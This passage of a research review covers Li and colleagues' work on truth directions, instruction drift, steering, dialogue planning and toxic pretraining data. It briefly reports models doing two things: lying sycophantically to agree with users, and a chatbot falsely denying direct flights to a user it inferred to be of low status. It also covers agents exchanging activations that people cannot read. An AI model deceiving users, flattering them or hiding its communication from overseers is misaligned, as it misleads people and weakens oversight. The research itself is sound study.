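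An earlier dispute concerned the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without access to the question. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that offers only two answers. They found that models scored similarly on both versions and concluded that past results were probably valid. Turner's criticism hardly affects ITI, because its main results come from written answers and its multiple-choice scores come from the probability of each answer separately, so the model never received the options together.

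The 2023 scores are now mostly of historical interest. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the original grading model is no longer supported, which makes the scores hard to reproduce exactly. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so newer models may have seen them in training. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, by January 2025 the highest scores often came from the most capable models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on the two-answer version.

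### Truth directions on new data and new models

A truth direction is more useful if it works beyond the data used to find it. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task generally fail on others. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that not every model has a consistent truth direction. It also finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated.

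A probe that accurately classifies simple statements as true or false can fail when they are negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences with "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on the original type but systematically confused true and false on the negated sentences. In the middle layers, they worked on both types. Probes for simple facts also transferred poorly to tasks that require several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. ITI's best head was in layer 14 of LLaMA-7B, but ranking heads only by accuracy within TruthfulQA could also select some whose probes fail on negation.

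Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but almost completely failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these types together worked on all of them, so a general direction does exist. But steering the smaller Llama-8B along a general direction made it slightly worse at preferring correct answers, so a direction can detect falsehoods without helping to prevent them.

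In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ITI on later models. This version adds a single vector to a whole layer instead of shifting selected heads. On multiple-choice questions about hallucination, it raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 58% to 88% and that of Gemma-7B from 72% to 78%, while Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 52%. The gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat was fragile: the average probability of the right option fell from 0.83 to 0.68 when they added role-playing text to the prompt. In a separate test on refusing requests, ITI failed all three of the benchmark's requirements (reliable control, preserved ability and robustness) on all four models.

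### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Few-shot prompting outperformed ITI in 2023, and later results were similar. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of making two Gemma 2 models express a given concept in their answers. They also measured the damage to fluency, reasoning, safety and other abilities. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

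The method closest to ITI, which adds the difference between two averages, did poorly. On the smaller model, it raised the expression of the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered fluency by 0.26 on a similar scale. Prompting raised expression of the concept by 0.96 and lowered fluency by only 0.01. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, raised it by 1.08 but made answers less relevant to the user's request than prompting did. Truthfulness was not among the concepts tested, so these results are indirect evidence about ITI.

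ITI pushes every token equally hard, which may be a weakness. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) studies how a prompt changes a model's activations and trains a steering method to imitate those changes, with a different strength for each token. The method did better than earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on some tests, though prompting was still better for complex instructions. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it had a stronger effect than prompting but did more damage.

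*From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that comparisons with fine-tuning are rarer, and steering does not always perform worse than other methods. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to make models reason about an argument's form without being influenced by its content. On English problems, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 95.0 with steering, compared with 98.6 with fine-tuning and 81.7 when prompted to reason step by step. Stronger steering sharply reduced performance on factual questions.

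## Later work on long conversations, planning and toxic training data

Prompting often works better than steering on a single question, but a chatbot may stop following a prompt as the conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for the *system prompt*, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell a chatbot how to behave. They call the gradual loss of the prompt's effect *instruction drift*.

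### Measuring instruction drift

Most of what a chatbot writes in a long conversation has nothing to do with its instructions, so reading transcripts is a poor way to measure drift. Li and colleagues instead had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other and added test questions afterwards:

1. Each copy gets its own system prompt. One might have to reply in French, and the other to respond joyfully to everything. One copy plays the user and opens with a random question, and they talk for eight rounds.
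2. The researchers return to each round, replace the user's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and have the chatbot answer that instead.
3. A short program scores the answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the score is a language detector's confidence that the answer is in French.

The benchmark has 100 system prompts, which cover languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice replies and facts to remember. In 200 conversations with random pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instructions less and less within the eight rounds and began to follow the other copy's. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions better, but its score still fell by 10%.

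In *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots*, a 2024 essay for The Gradient, Li estimates that eight rounds of conversation come to only about 1,600 tokens. Some models at the time could accept 100,000.

### Fading attention as an explanation

Li and colleagues measured the share of an attention head's total weight that went to the system prompt as LLaMA2-7B wrote each token of its replies in 12 conversations. In the head they plotted, this share stayed almost constant within a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over the growing text, the share would have fallen smoothly, regardless of who wrote the text.

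They explain this pattern with a simplified transformer, in which each token is an arrow in the space of activations. They assume that the system prompt's arrows all lie in a narrow cone and that the attention layers never move an arrow out of it. Every token the chatbot writes is then a positive mixture of earlier arrows, so it stays in or near the cone. The user's tokens can point outside the cone and widen it, so the system prompt's arrows take up a smaller part of it.

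The mathematics gives little idea of how fast this happens. Li and colleagues prove that n random user tokens widen the cone to the whole space with probability at least 1 − η if

n ≥ 4D + 2 log(1/η)

where D is the number of activations per token. D is 8,192 in LLaMA2-chat-70B, so the guarantee needs more than 32,000 tokens, about 20 times as many as in Li's estimate for eight rounds. The width of the cone is also only a stand-in for attention.

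Li and colleagues call the link between attention and drift a hypothesis, since they had only observed the two together, and in different models. To act on it, they proposed *split-softmax*, which raises the system prompt's share from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1. It multiplies the attention weights as follows:

- tokens in the system prompt: πᵏ / π
- all other tokens: (1 − πᵏ) / (1 − π)

For example, if π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is 0.2. Each token in the system prompt gets five times its previous weight, and every other token loses about 17% of theirs. The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internals.

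Split-softmax also lowers the model's general ability, which the researchers measured as a drop in accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions. They compared it with repeating the system prompt during the conversation, and with a method that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. For the same drop on MMLU, split-softmax kept the chatbot at least as close to its instructions, on average, as the other two methods did. But turn by turn, repeating the prompt worked better late in the conversation, when drift matters most. Repetition takes up space in the context window, though, and the comparison used only five system prompts.

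### Newer measurements of drift

Newer models still drift, though in different ways. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models on 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and found that the models followed users' constraints less accurately as the conversations grew longer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked activations over conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to their usual assistant persona when discussing code or writing, but moved far from it when discussing users' emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

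*ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions and found drift at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, followed by a slight decline. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Li's finding that drift grows gradually, because a tenth of a long session may be more than eight rounds. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted most in these tests, Claude Fable 5.1 less, and GPT-6 hardly at all. In his essay, Li had called drift "inevitable" for transformer chatbots under current prompting. That claim is stronger than the one in his paper and now looks doubtful.

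Fading attention is probably not the only cause either. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-Mini kept to its goal consistently once the system prompt stated explicitly that it had to use the whole budget. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that break a constraint they can still restate accurately. The instruction is evidently still available to them, although asking them to restate it may draw their attention back to it.

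*DIAL* (2026) provides a more direct test, because it steers every token with the same strength and doesn't rely on an instruction in the prompt. The effect still weakened, and over turns 2 to 10 the method scored 0.65 points lower than when the same requests came on their own. A version trained on long contexts scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10. This fits another of Li and colleagues' explanations, that developers train chatbots mainly on continuing text or on single replies and then use them for long conversations.

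### Planning and other uses of a frozen model

In the essay, Li argues that staying on task is only a minimum requirement, and that chatbots also lack a purpose. To plan a trip, for instance, a good assistant has to find out over several exchanges what the travellers want. The original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards one reply at a time, so it doesn't teach a model to ask questions that will improve its later replies. Li guesses that more dialogue data would help but wouldn't be enough. The essay includes no experiment to distinguish a lack of purpose from a lack of suitable training, and Li sets aside newer training methods.

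In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a small planner that treats each utterance as a move in a game. Before each reply, the planner takes the model's activations at the last token and produces 64 numbers, which a matrix turns into two artificial tokens at the start of the model's input. Reinforcement learning changes only the planner, so the language model can't lose its fluency in training. On Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations such as negotiations, the planner raised Llama-2-7B-chat's score from 3.24 to 3.59. GPT-4 scored 3.53, but the difference between the two models was well within the margin of error. The conversations lasted only three rounds, and GPT-4 also judged them. Li and Yiming Wang shared first authorship.

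*Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to single answers. A model wrote 48 answers to each problem, and a linear probe trained on its activations chose among them. With Code-LLaMA-7B, this raised the share of correct programs on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, from 29% for a single random sample to 46%. Always taking the most probable next token gave 38%, and fine-tuning on successful answers gave 42%. A perfect selector would have reached 76%, so the model often produced a correct program that the probe failed to choose. The probe trains in seconds, but every answer then requires 48 samples. Li was the first of six authors.

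*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024), on which Li was the fifth author, describes a dashboard that lets users see and change a chatbot's assumptions about them. The team trained linear probes on simulated conversations to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B. When a user's socioeconomic status was set to low, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. In a study with 19 people, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). As with ITI, the directions that read an attribute best were not the best for changing it.

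In the last of these projects, *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025), Vignav Ramesh (first author) and Li run model A partway on an input, copy its activations at the last token into model B, and have B write the answer. In one test, A is given the fact that Alice is at the Acropolis, and B is asked to name the country. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, B was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% when A sent a written message.

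The paper's main result is a 27% gain over written debate, for less than a quarter of the computation. This is a relative gain on a set of logic questions, where accuracy rose from 37% with written debate to 47% with activations. The larger of the two models scored 42% on these questions on its own. On school mathematics, written debate scored higher, at 75% to 64%. People also can't read activations as they can a written message. Ramesh and Li accept this drawback, but suggest that a message's effect on the receiving model might help researchers interpret it.

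### Why toxic data might help

All of these methods start with a trained model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether different training data would make a model easier to control later. Developers commonly filter toxic text out of the data for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. Li and colleagues suspected that a model that has seen little toxic text represents toxicity poorly, mixing it with unrelated concepts, so steering against toxicity would damage other abilities.

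They measure this mixing as *entanglement*. If vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other feature's direction:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others. As a made-up example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, so a shift of 1 along the first also moves the activations by 0.6 along the second. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

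√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M))

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny transformer with four activations per token. Its training data came from three simple generators, each producing four distinct sequences, so the network had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The formula gives a minimum of 0.43 for this case. They then varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the network ten times on each mixture. When that generator was rare, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share of the data grew, the entanglement of its features fell towards the average for the rest, about 0.8.

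### Language models trained on 4chan

The larger experiment used Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained it from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models for each mixture.

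Toxic data improved the models' ability to recognise toxic text, and a moderate amount also raised their MMLU scores. Linear probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the 25% model than on the clean one, and probes on more attention heads reached high accuracy. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because probe accuracy measures how well a property can be read, not its entanglement, or overlap, with other properties.

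The researchers then applied ITI to 30 attention heads at three strengths, and separately tried a prompt that asked for respectful output. An automated tool rated the toxicity of the models' continuations from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts:

| Pretraining data | Control method | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
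| Clean | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

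Without any control, the model trained on 10% toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. When both were strongly steered, it was far less toxic, scoring 2.6 against 19.8 on Toxigen, but its loss was also much higher (3.23 against 2.88), so this comparison overstates its advantage. Medium steering of the 10% model and strong steering of the clean model gave similar losses, 2.85 and 2.88. With those settings, the 10% model did much better on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

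The case for toxic data is stronger when the steering is weak. With weak steering, the 10% model was less toxic on both tests than the clean model with medium steering, and it also had a lower loss. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

The benefit extended beyond steering to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. With 10% toxic data, toxicity after DPO fell from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the loss barely changed (2.71 and 2.73). Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, benefited much less: its Toxigen score fell from 39.3 to 37.6, and its loss rose from 2.68 to 2.71.

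Li and colleagues say they definitively answer whether to filter toxic data, but their experiment is too small for that. The models had a billion parameters and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and all the toxic text came from 4chan. Because the researchers added the 4chan posts to a fixed amount of clean text, the models given toxic data also trained on more data overall. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic data by experiment rather than recommending 25%.

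### Later evidence on filtering

Research on dangerous knowledge, by contrast, supports filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and were hard to retrain to acquire it. It discusses Li's paper and suggests that filtering may work for specific scientific knowledge but not for toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also considers filtering effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists difficulties including cost, filtering errors and the fact that a text's harmfulness depends on context.

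*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a reason for the difference. In its experiments, models were trained on data with medical text removed, then trained to refuse medical questions. Removing individual tokens made the refusal training easier, while removing whole documents made it harder. A model that has never seen medical terms can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. But toxic text consists largely of words the model has seen in harmless contexts, so it has to learn what makes a particular use of them toxic.

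Toxic data still carries a risk if later training doesn't remove its effects. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a small proportion of unsafe training examples raised the rate of unsafe replies from Llama3.1-8B from 32.0% to 40.7% on one test. This agrees with Li's results for models without steering, but doesn't show how well such a model would respond to later steering or DPO.

The benefits of filtering alone may not last either. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that filtering the pretraining data of image generators reduced unsafe images with almost no loss of quality. But later fine-tuning on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe images in every model tested.
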